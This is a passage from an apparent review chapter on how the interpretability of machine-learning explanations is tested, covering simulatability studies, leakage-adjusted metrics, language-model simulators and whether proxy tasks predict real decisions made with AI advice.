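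Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues base the experiments on the view that interpretability is a latent property, meaning one that researchers can neither change nor measure directly. Researchers can change things that may influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the coefficients or the design of the screen, and then measure what people do, such as how well they predict the model's output or catch its mistakes. On this view, a model is interpretable if it changes people's behavior in the right way, and a designer's feeling that it looks simple is not evidence of interpretability.

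This is a good rule for anyone who claims that a model helps its users, because the designers' intuitions were wrong here even about a model that adds two terms. But the results make it hard to treat interpretability as a single property. Participants simulated the transparent two-feature model's predictions most accurately, but they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than they followed other models', and they did badly on the unusual apartments. The researchers accept that different factors can affect different outcomes and that designers have many goals. It would be clearer to name the outcome each time than to call a model interpretable in general.

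A purely behavioral definition also leaves out faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map helps users but misdescribes the model, so it would pass any test based only on how well people perform.

The researchers still saw reasons to make models transparent. They note that policymakers may demand transparency when judges use a model, to be sure that it does not rely on race, and that access to internals makes some kinds of debugging much easier. They had themselves read the coefficients, seen that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and used this to invent the three-bathroom apartment. Many participants who were shown the same coefficients still accepted a price close to the model's. What people can do with a model's internals therefore depends partly on who they are and what they are looking for, so a behavioral test that includes only lay users will miss what developers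 can learn from those internals.

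## Testing whether people can predict a model's output

In the apartment experiments, guessing the price the model would predict was one task among several. Other researchers made this kind of guess their main test of an explanation, reasoning that someone who understands why a model produces its outputs should be able to predict its output for a new input. This is simulatability in the looser sense, without Lipton's requirement that the person work through every calculation.

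In their 2020 study of five explanation methods, Hase and Bansal measured the effect of an explanation as

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy after explanations} - \text{accuracy before explanations}$$

Accuracy here is the share of inputs for which people correctly predict what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. Suppose a loan officer correctly predicts the bank model's decision for 20 of 32 applications, then for 23 of 32 after seeing explanations. Her accuracy has risen by 9.4 percentage points, which is the measured effect of the explanations. If she knows that the model wrongly turns down self-employed people, she should predict a refusal for a self-employed applicant even if she would approve the loan herself.

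### Two tests and four controls

In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, people study 16 inputs along with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new test inputs. They then go back over the 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predict the outputs for the same test inputs again. They can't look back at the examples while predicting.

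In the counterfactual simulation test, people see an input, its correct answer and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. They do this first without explanations, then again with an explanation of the original output.

The design includes four controls, each of which removes a way of getting a misleading score:

| Control | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| The explained inputs are not the ones people are tested on | LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so people could simply read off the answer |
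| People first predict without explanations | Some inputs are easy to predict anyway, so a high score alone says little about the explanation |
| The model is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half | People could do well by giving the correct answer, since the model is usually right |
| People must answer every item | People who can skip items may answer only where an explanation clearly applies, which favors methods that cover few cases |

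The third control matters most when the model is accurate. One of the models classified movie reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81 percent of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the model would predict about 81 percent of its outputs on an ordinary sample, but only 50 percent on a balanced sample, where the model was wrong half the time. In the counterfactual test, the researchers also chose the edits so that the output changed half the time. However, participants saw far more of the model's mistakes than ordinary users would, so the scores measure how well they understood its peculiarities rather than how often it would surprise them in daily use.

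### What the students could predict

The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and had passed a screening test. Some worked with the movie reviews and others with records of people's age, work and other details. A second neural network used these records to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, a task similar to the loan example.

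Three of the five methods were LIME, Anchor and prototypes. The fourth, called Decision Boundary, shows a short series of edits that would reverse the model's output. The fifth, Composite, puts all the others on one screen. Before they saw explanations, participants predicted about 63 percent of the outputs for reviews and 71 percent for income records. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests and reported these changes, in percentage points:

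| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 (p = .014) | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 (p = .032) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two results with p-values are statistically significant at the usual level of .05, and they are not strong evidence. If no explanation had any effect and the 20 comparisons were independent, two or more would come out significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because the table counts every response twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. Neither result is significant after a strict correction for 20 comparisons, which requires a p-value below .0025, or even after a correction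 for ten, which requires one below .005.

The small number of participants is another weakness. Hase and Bansal aimed for at least three full tests in each of the ten combinations of method and data, and assigned the remaining participants to Composite. LIME's gain on income records therefore comes from 179 responses by a handful of students. The researchers accounted for differences between people by repeatedly resampling both participants and items, but this can understate the uncertainty when there are so few participants.

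The pattern across the last two columns may be more informative than either significant result. All five methods have a positive estimate on the counterfactual test, with a simple average of about 6 points, while the average on the forward test is close to zero. People also repeated the forward test and did not improve, which makes practice a less likely explanation for the counterfactual gain. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, so the forward test may have measured memory as well as understanding.

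In one example, students had to predict the model's output for an edited review. The model had rated the original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the important positive words, and both remained, so a reader could work out that the output would stay positive. Five of six responses were correct with LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six before the explanations.

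The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model rated it positive. The edit changed these phrases to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output became negative. Anchor had given the word "bittersweet" as its condition for a positive rating, so once that word was gone, people could not use the rule to predict the new output. LIME gave five words tiny weights, which implied that changing them would make no difference. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations. Anchor's rule may have been accurate, but it described what was enough for a positive rating, and the students needed to know what the rating depended on. The computer-generated edits also often produced sentences that no reviewer would write, as in this example.

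Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings on both kinds of data. Composite averaged 5.1 on income records, where it raised people's accuracy by a third of a percentage point. Prototypes received the lowest average there, 4.2. Hase and Bansal compared individual ratings with individual predictions and found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated more highly.

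The researchers noted that they had not shown ratings and accuracy to be unrelated. For reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An increase of five percentage points per rating point would be a strong relationship over a seven-point scale, so the data do not rule out a strong relationship.

### Feedback, rules and arithmetic

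Two years earlier, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) had tested whether people could learn to predict a model that answers questions about pictures. The model had quirks, such as often basing its answer on the first few words of the question. It also tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. The researchers recruited 280 crowdworkers, each of whom considered one question about 100 pictures. Some workers guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer.

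During the first 50 pictures, some workers learned after each guess what the model had actually done. This feedback helped a great deal:

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.66% | 75.75% | 13.09 points |
| What exactly will it answer? | 21.27% | 51.11% | 29.84 points |

Explanations made no significant difference to performance on either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, maps of the words and image regions it gave most weight to, and a saliency map from a method called Grad-CAM. They showed these explanations with feedback, without feedback, and only during the first 50 pictures.

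Hase and Bansal write that no earlier study had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. That seems unfair to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who compared workers who received feedback and explanations with workers who received feedback alone. Hase and Bansal also criticize the use of explanations alongside the items people were predicting. This would normally make explanations look better than they are, so it can't account for a null result. A small sample might account for it, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided 280 workers among seven questions, two tasks and several arrangements, and could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

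The saliency maps did contain some useful information. A small neural network that used the question and the saliency map predicted the model's failures 73 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one that used the question and general features of the picture. The workers may have been unable to interpret that information. The researchers had trouble too, and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that did not exist when they tried the tasks themselves.

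Other experimenters gave people the complete rule and asked them to apply it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a set of if-then rules hard to use. They set the tasks among aliens to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. In one version, meant to feel low-stakes, a system recommended meals using rules such as "if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, suggest dairy or vegetables". In the other, which had the same logical structure but was meant to feel high-stakes, the system recommended medicines.

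Participants did three tasks with each set of rules. They worked out the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and decided whether a change in the alien's situation would change the result. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often a condition was repeated, and the number of newly defined concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. For example, a bank's rules might define "unsettled" as having moved house or changed jobs within a year, then refer to unsettled applicants.

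New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, across the tasks and both versions. An earlier report by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that almost any added complexity slowed people down, and that extra lines and new concepts did so much more than repetition. This is useful to designers, who often limit the length of a rule set without considering how many new terms it introduces. But Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, so they measured how easily people can use a perfectly accurate explanation, and most explanations of large networks are less accurate than that.

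In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested simulatability in Lipton's stricter sense by asking 1,000 people to run a model by hand. Participants used a form that listed which numbers to multiply and add, and they filled in the results until they reached a yes or no. They then had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing it. Slack and colleagues thought that a defense lawyer might need both skills, first to check that a client's risk score was correct and then to argue about how much a small change in the facts would alter it.

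The researchers proposed a simple measure of difficulty, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular input. In their example, the computer performs three operations at each branching point of a decision tree. It looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the tree and makes a comparison. At the end it needs only the lookup and the check. An input that passes through five branching points therefore takes 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 operations, while one that passes through ten takes 10 × 3 + 2 = 32, so the same tree can be easier to follow for one input than for another.

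As the number of operations rose, participants took longer and made more mistakes on the two tasks combined. They did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks. The largest networks, which had a single hidden layer of three units, were too difficult for them. Nobody could simulate a modern network this way, so researchers studying large models use the looser definition.

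Slack and colleagues note that in six studies of 150 people each, Lage's group found that people responded more slowly to complex rules but were not significantly less accurate. The two findings are compatible because a long list of rules mainly takes more time to search, while every additional multiplication is another chance to make an error that affects the final answer.

In all these tests, people can guess the answer without looking at the explanation, because it is shown separately from the multiple-choice question. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a task meant to avoid this problem. It used models that generate an image from a short list of internal numbers. Participants moved sliders that controlled these numbers until the image matched a target, so they couldn't finish without engaging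 with the model. Their performance distinguished models in which each slider changed one recognizable thing, such as size or position, from models in which each slider changed several things at once, more reliably than a conventional question-and-answer task did. The method works only when the model has few enough internal numbers to put on sliders.

### Replacing people with models

Tests on people are slow. When Hase and two colleagues acted as their own participants for a later study, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, they needed 1,800 answers to cover less than 1 percent of the data. In that study, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also trained a second model to take the person's place. This simulator, based on the language model T5, receives an input and an explanation and predicts the first model's output.

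Researchers used a simulator, which tries to predict a model's output, to test explanations in ordinary language, such as a sentence about why the answer to a question is "exhaustion". These explanations often give the answer away. Based on the simulator's predictions, even explanations written by people did so an estimated 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. A simulator can score well by copying the answer, so a high score does not necessarily show that the reasons are informative.

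Hase and colleagues did not consider leakage bad in itself, since good explanations often mention the conclusion. They corrected for it by dividing the cases into two groups. A case is leaking ($k=1$) if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, and nonleaking ($k=0$) if it cannot. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the average effect of the explanation within each group, averaged over the two groups:

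$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,:\, k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $\hat{e}_i$ the explanation, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's output and $n_k$ the number of cases in the group. The first term in the sum is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The second term is defined the same way, except that the simulator is given only the input.

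Imagine that a bank's model writes a sentence about each of ten decisions. Eight sentences are like "Refused because her income is too low", which leaks the decision. The other two mention only an applicant's steady job, although the model refused her, and so point the wrong way. The simulator's results might be:

| Group | Cases | Correct from the application alone | Correct with the sentence as well | Average effect |
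|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | +0.375 |
| Nonleaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the explanations, overall accuracy rises from 6 out of 10 to 8 out of 10, but LAS is (0.375 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.0625, or about −6 points, because the explanations that did not give the decision away were misleading. One system in the study had a similar result on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator predicted 94 percent of the system's outputs when given its explanations, but the system's LAS score was −16.

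Explanations written by people scored 4 points on that task and 15 on a set of common-sense questions. The best system scored 7 and 10, about the same given the margins of error. It generated an explanation for each possible answer, then chose an answer with all the explanations as input. A drawback of weighting the groups equally is that if 97 percent of explanations leak, the remaining 3 percent determine half of the score.

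To check whether the simulator could stand in for people, three of the researchers did its task for 600 cases. Their judgments of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with the simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but agreement about which explanations helped was weaker (0.29). Of the 159 cases where the explanation helped the simulator, it helped the human in only 50 and made no difference in most of the others. Hase and colleagues call this a moderate correlation. It may be good enough for comparing averages over thousands of cases, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation would help a particular person.

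Crowdworkers also rated the explanations. Their ratings did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. This may partly explain why ratings did not predict accuracy in Hase and Bansal's study, although that study used a different kind of explanation.

Another solution to leakage is to withhold the explanation during the test. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The student sees the teacher's explanations during training, then has to predict its outputs on new inputs without them. The value of the explanations is the increase in how often student and teacher agree:

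$$\text{benefit} = A(f_{S,\hat{E}},\, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}},\, f_T)$$

In this formula, $A$ is the share of test inputs on which two models agree, $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,\hat{E}}$ is a student trained with explanations and $f_{S,\hat{D}}$ is one trained without them. The procedure resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test, except that the student is a model rather than a person, so it can be trained on thousands of examples without fatigue causing it to forget them.

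Researchers soon began using the score to improve explanations as well as to evaluate them. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes a way to adjust explanations so that student models imitate their teacher model better. An explanation tuned this way might be useful to a neural network but mean little to a person. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues' own study with people gave significantly different results from their automated test, which they had not designed to reproduce such a study.

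Others still relied on it. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, used student models to compare ways of highlighting important text, and found that links between phrases in two passages helped the student models most. They justified the method by citing an "established" correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations, but the results from Hase's and Pruthi's groups support that correlation less strongly than "established" implies. They also let the student models see the highlights during the test, because they reasoned that highlights add no information to the text. But the choice of highlighted words can depend on the model's output, so it might reveal that output.

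### Simulators that skip the explanation

Large language models can write explanations of their own answers and can also act as simulators without special training. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations that models write. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's missed payments as the reason. A reader would infer that the model would treat the same applicant more favorably if she had always paid on time. The researcher can change that detail and run the model again. If the model doesn't treat her more favorably, the reader understood the explanation correctly but the explanation was wrong about the model. The test therefore also provides evidence about faithfulness, but only for the changes the researcher tries.

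According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that models do not consistently behave as their explanations imply. The paper also reports that Limpijankit and others (2025) extended the method to longer generated text and found that explanations helped more with tasks that require a skill than with those that require knowledge.

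Different automated tests can disagree. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attributions put into words with explanations the model wrote itself. The model's own step-by-step reasoning was much more useful for predicting its answers. They ran the comparison with a language model as judge and again with student models. For template-based attributions, the two sets of results correlated weakly or even negatively, so improvements measured by the judge did not reliably carry over to the student models.

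In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported the more basic problem that language-model simulators can predict a model's outputs well while largely ignoring the explanation. Their experiments extended an automated test that Poché and others had published the year before. In this test, a simulator reads about a text classifier, such as one that identifies a person's job from a short biography. It may also see 20 examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts.

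The researchers balanced the texts, as Hase and Bansal had, so that the classifier was right on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct answer should therefore score about 0.5. But simulators given only a task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since the classifier got half of the texts wrong, a score of 0.7 means that the simulator matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs. Even with balancing, a simulator can score well if it gets the same texts wrong in the same way as the classifier.

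Explanations added little when Poché and colleagues tested feature attributions, written reasons and "concepts", which are descriptions of patterns in the classifier's internal activations. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, and the fourth got worse. The quality of the description hardly seemed to matter. To explain the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. They generally scored lower when explicitly told to imitate the classifier even where they disagreed with it.

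The earlier version of the test addressed this problem by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator couldn't solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new form of leakage. They invented an explanation that consists only of the class name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every real method because it revealed what the label stood for, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

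The researchers leave open the possibility that simulators may sometimes use explanations. The gains were small but statistically significant for most simulators, and they were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, on which the classifier performed poorly. The researchers recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, including a larger share of the classifier's errors, testing several simulators, and comparing results against a worthless explanation like theirs. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make more use of the explanation, though they might also be better at solving the task without it.

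## Whether proxy tasks and ratings predict real decisions

A loan officer decides on loans and rarely needs to predict what the bank's model will say, so predicting its output is only a proxy task, a stand-in for her real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, an IUI paper, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on such a task carry over to decisions. They showed the same two styles of explanation to people who predicted an AI's answers and to people who made decisions with its help. People preferred one style when predicting and the other when deciding. When deciding, they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the style they preferred.

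### One set of plates, two tasks

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of plates of food. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether fat makes up at least 30 percent of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. It was right about 18 plates and wrong about six, and the mistakes came at the same points in the sequence for every participant.

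Buçinca and colleagues used two styles of explanation, which they call inductive and deductive. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI identified as similar, and people had to work out what the plates had in common. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Either style could reveal a mistake. On one plate, for example, the AI's list had avocados and bacon where the photograph showed apples and beets. Everyone who received explanations saw one style for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12.

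In the proxy experiment, 183 American crowdworkers saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, then guessed what the AI would decide. The researchers revealed the fat content to measure how well people understood the AI, regardless of their knowledge of nutrition. In the decision experiment, 102 other crowdworkers answered the fat question themselves without seeing the true content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only its answer and 18 had no AI.

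| Measure | Predicting: example plates | Predicting: ingredient list | Deciding: example plates | Deciding: ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who trusted this style more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.94 | n/a | n/a |
| Correct answers, all plates | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
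| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(The 74 and 73 percent are calculated from the separate scores for plates where the AI was right and where it was wrong.)

The differences in trust and preference are modest but statistically significant in both experiments, and they point in opposite directions. Ratings from the proxy task would therefore have misled a designer about which style people would like when making decisions.

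The decision experiment provides the strongest case against relying on ratings. On questions with two possible answers, people accepted the AI's wrong answers 52 percent of the time with ingredient lists and 37 percent of the time with example plates, yet they trusted the lists more. However, a designer following the proxy-task ratings would have chosen the example plates, which were better for catching mistakes.

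The evidence against measuring accuracy on a proxy task is weaker. Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the explanation styles. A gap appeared only in the decision-making experiment, when the AI was wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues did not directly test whether it differed from the gap in the proxy experiment.

Unlike Hase and Bansal's test, the proxy task also let participants score well without using the explanations, because it did not balance right and wrong outputs. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right three times in four, so always giving the true answer would have predicted 75 percent of the AI's decisions. Participants averaged 64 percent. Many of them may have found the explanations confusing or answered carelessly, and a better proxy task might have been a better predictor of people's real decisions.

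Explanations seemed to help people decide. Their accuracy was 46 percent with no AI (no better than chance), 68 percent with the AI's answer alone and 74 percent with explanations. The reported p-value for the improvement from 68 to 74 percent is .02, but the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI alone.

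### Why predicting and deciding can differ

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People who have to predict the AI's answer can't see it, so they have to study the explanation for clues, while people who have to make a decision can accept the AI's answer and skip the explanation.

In the proxy experiment, people rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, and 61 percent said the lists took more thought. The researchers suspect that participants making actual decisions avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer. These participants may also have assumed that an AI was more competent if its reasons took more thought.

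This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The researchers did not ask about mental demand in the decision experiment or measure how long people looked at the explanations. The tasks also differed in other ways. People in the prediction task knew the true fat content, so they could often tell when the AI was about to make a mistake, and this alone could have changed which style of explanation they trusted. They also earned $2, while people in the decision task earned $5.

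A third study offers some support for the attention account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. The researchers expected the participants' preferences to match those in the decision experiment, but they were closer to those in the proxy experiment. Eight people preferred the example plates, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers suggest that talking through a decision makes people study the explanation, which would mean that thinking aloud, a standard way to test interfaces, changes how people use the explanations being tested.

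But a split of eight to three could easily happen by chance, and graduate students in a lab may differ from crowdworkers in other ways. Many participants said the example plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw those plates.

Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results. No independent team seems to have published a replication, so the other evidence comes from different tasks.

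Some of that evidence also counts against relying on ratings. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw rules explaining the advice reported a better understanding of the system than people who saw no explanations, but they were no better at predicting what it would do and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but contain no real information. The useful explanations significantly improved people's performance, though not in every comparison with no explanation. Survey ratings did not differ between the groups.

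Research on data visualization has a similar problem with simplified tasks. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) reports experiments in which people either judged information or made an equivalent decision based on it. In emotionally charged scenarios, decisions were more accurate than judgments. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they concluded that judgment tasks are not a safe substitute for decisions.

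### What this means for the three levels of testing

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, predicting the AI's answer counts as human-grounded evaluation. Buçinca and colleagues place their decision task in the more demanding category, application-grounded evaluation, because the participants were the kind of people the system was meant for. That classification seems generous, since the AI was simulated and wrong answers did not affect anyone's diet. The study is probably better described as a comparison of two simplified tasks, one of which was closer to real use.

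Their results still help show what a simplified task has to preserve, a question Doshi-Velez and Kim left open. If the attention account is right, a test of decision support should let people ignore the explanation, because real users can.

Buçinca's study doesn't show that proxy tasks always mislead, because it tested only one subject area, two styles of explanation and one simulated AI, and participants without help did no better than chance. A doctor or fraud analyst has more knowledge to compare with an explanation and may use the explanation differently. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites the study as evidence that performance on a proxy task did not predict performance on a real one. That claim is too strong, since overall accuracy did not differ between the two styles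 on either task.

Amarasinghe and colleagues' own experiment shows that testing professionals on their real task can also give misleading results. They revisited a study by Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), *How can I choose an explainer?*, in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. The earlier study found that explanations improved the analysts' accuracy. However, half of its purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent of those the analysts normally reviewed, and it counted every mistake equally.

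The new study used the same analysts but with the real fraud rate. It measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, so approving a large fraudulent purchase counted for more than blocking a small legitimate one. None of the three explanation methods improved on showing the analysts the model's score alone. The analysts and their task were the same in both studies, so the difference in results probably came from the mix of cases, the measure of success or other changes to the design.

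### When predicting the model is useful in itself

Researchers usually defend proxy tasks as cheaper and easier to control. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow research. Their own proxy experiment saved little money compared with their decision experiment, because both used crowdworkers rather than more expensive professionals. At the advertised rates, payments came to about $400 for the proxy experiment and about $565 for the decision experiment.

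A better defense is that understanding a model can be valuable even when it doesn't improve a particular decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's decisions, on a task where they cannot rely on prior knowledge or visual intuition. If they predict better than chance, they must have learned something about the AI's rule. A decision experiment shows this less clearly, because people can decide well by copying an accurate model they don't understand.

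Amarasinghe and colleagues object that people rarely have to predict a model's output in real life. This is true of most loan officers, but some jobs do require prediction. An auditor may need to know how a bank's model would treat self-employed applicants, and a safety driver in a self-driving car needs to anticipate when the car will brake for no reason. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sensibly lists correct prediction as one sign of a successful explanation while treating performance in actual use as a deciding test.

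### Simulated users

Valerie Chen and four colleagues tried to make tests cheaper while keeping the user's real task. Their paper, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, which replace the participant with a machine-learning model. The researcher chooses a task and trains a separate model for each kind of explanation, using the information a person would see and the correct answers. Each model then answers new questions. If one does much better than another, its explanation probably contains more information relevant to the task.

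The researchers compared simulated users with people on three tasks. These are some of their results, using the largest amount of data they tried:

| Question | Explanation | Simulated user correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Will the output rise if this feature increases? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
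| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None, only outputs | 67% | 41% |

The last two comparisons are more convincing. LIME's advantage on the second task makes sense because its weights indicate which way the output will move near a given input, while SHAP's scores don't. On the third task, where the error was replacing missing ages with an average, SHAP was much more useful than LIME. So the best explanation depends on the question, and the simulated users identified it both times.

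The first comparison is weaker because the human scores come from Hase and Bansal's small study. Unlike their participants, the simulated user saw the explanation for each input while predicting its output, so LIME's display may have revealed the answer.

Simulated users also process everything they receive, so testing with them can identify explanations that contain too little information to help, but not useful explanations that people would skip, the problem Buçinca and colleagues suspected. The SimEvals paper recommends using simulations to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human study.

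Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried SimEvals on the fraud analysts' task. The simulated users did not do significantly better with any of the three explanation methods than with the model's score alone, which matches the analysts' result. But the results could match simply because both tests were too small to detect a difference. The simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions on individual purchases about as well as the fraud model's own score did, so there is little sign that they reproduced the analysts' reasoning.

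More recently, researchers have used language models in place of human participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven models repeat one human study of explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions, though the results varied between models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They mostly checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

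That figure is less impressive than it looks because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. Kenny and colleagues also left a second test of reliance out of their main results because the language models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. None of the five studies compared a proxy task with a decision, so it is unknown whether simulated participants would reproduce the reversal that Buçinca and colleagues found. Kenny and colleagues themselves recommend the method as a supplement to user studies.

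### What an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the decision instead of looking for a better proxy. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly, and calculate the most that an explanation could improve the decision:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$R_X$ is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff after seeing the details of each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average payoff from making the best single choice for every case. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Finding the disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate the possible gain, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of $R_\varnothing$. If the gain had been close to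 zero, testing explanations on that decision would have had little point.

The formula does not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss or misread. Researchers can use the formula to determine whether a task leaves room for improvement, but they must still compare people's decisions with and without the explanation to measure how much of that improvement it delivers.

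## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation can err by rejecting correct advice or by accepting wrong advice (overreliance). Many researchers hoped explanations would reduce both mistakes, because seeing a reason that makes no sense should help her recognize bad advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this hope in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at CHI in 2021. (Gagan Bansal, the lead author, is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) They looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. People who received a model's advice achieved this on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On two of the tasks, the usual kind of explanation made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was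 wrong.

### Why the model should be about as accurate as the people

Earlier experiments had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them, the model alone was much more accurate than people alone, and also more accurate than people working with the model. The apartment experiments fit this pattern, as do Buçinca's experiments on the fat content of meals. Anything that makes people defer to such a model will improve their decisions, even if it teaches them nothing, and the best policy would be to let the model decide alone.

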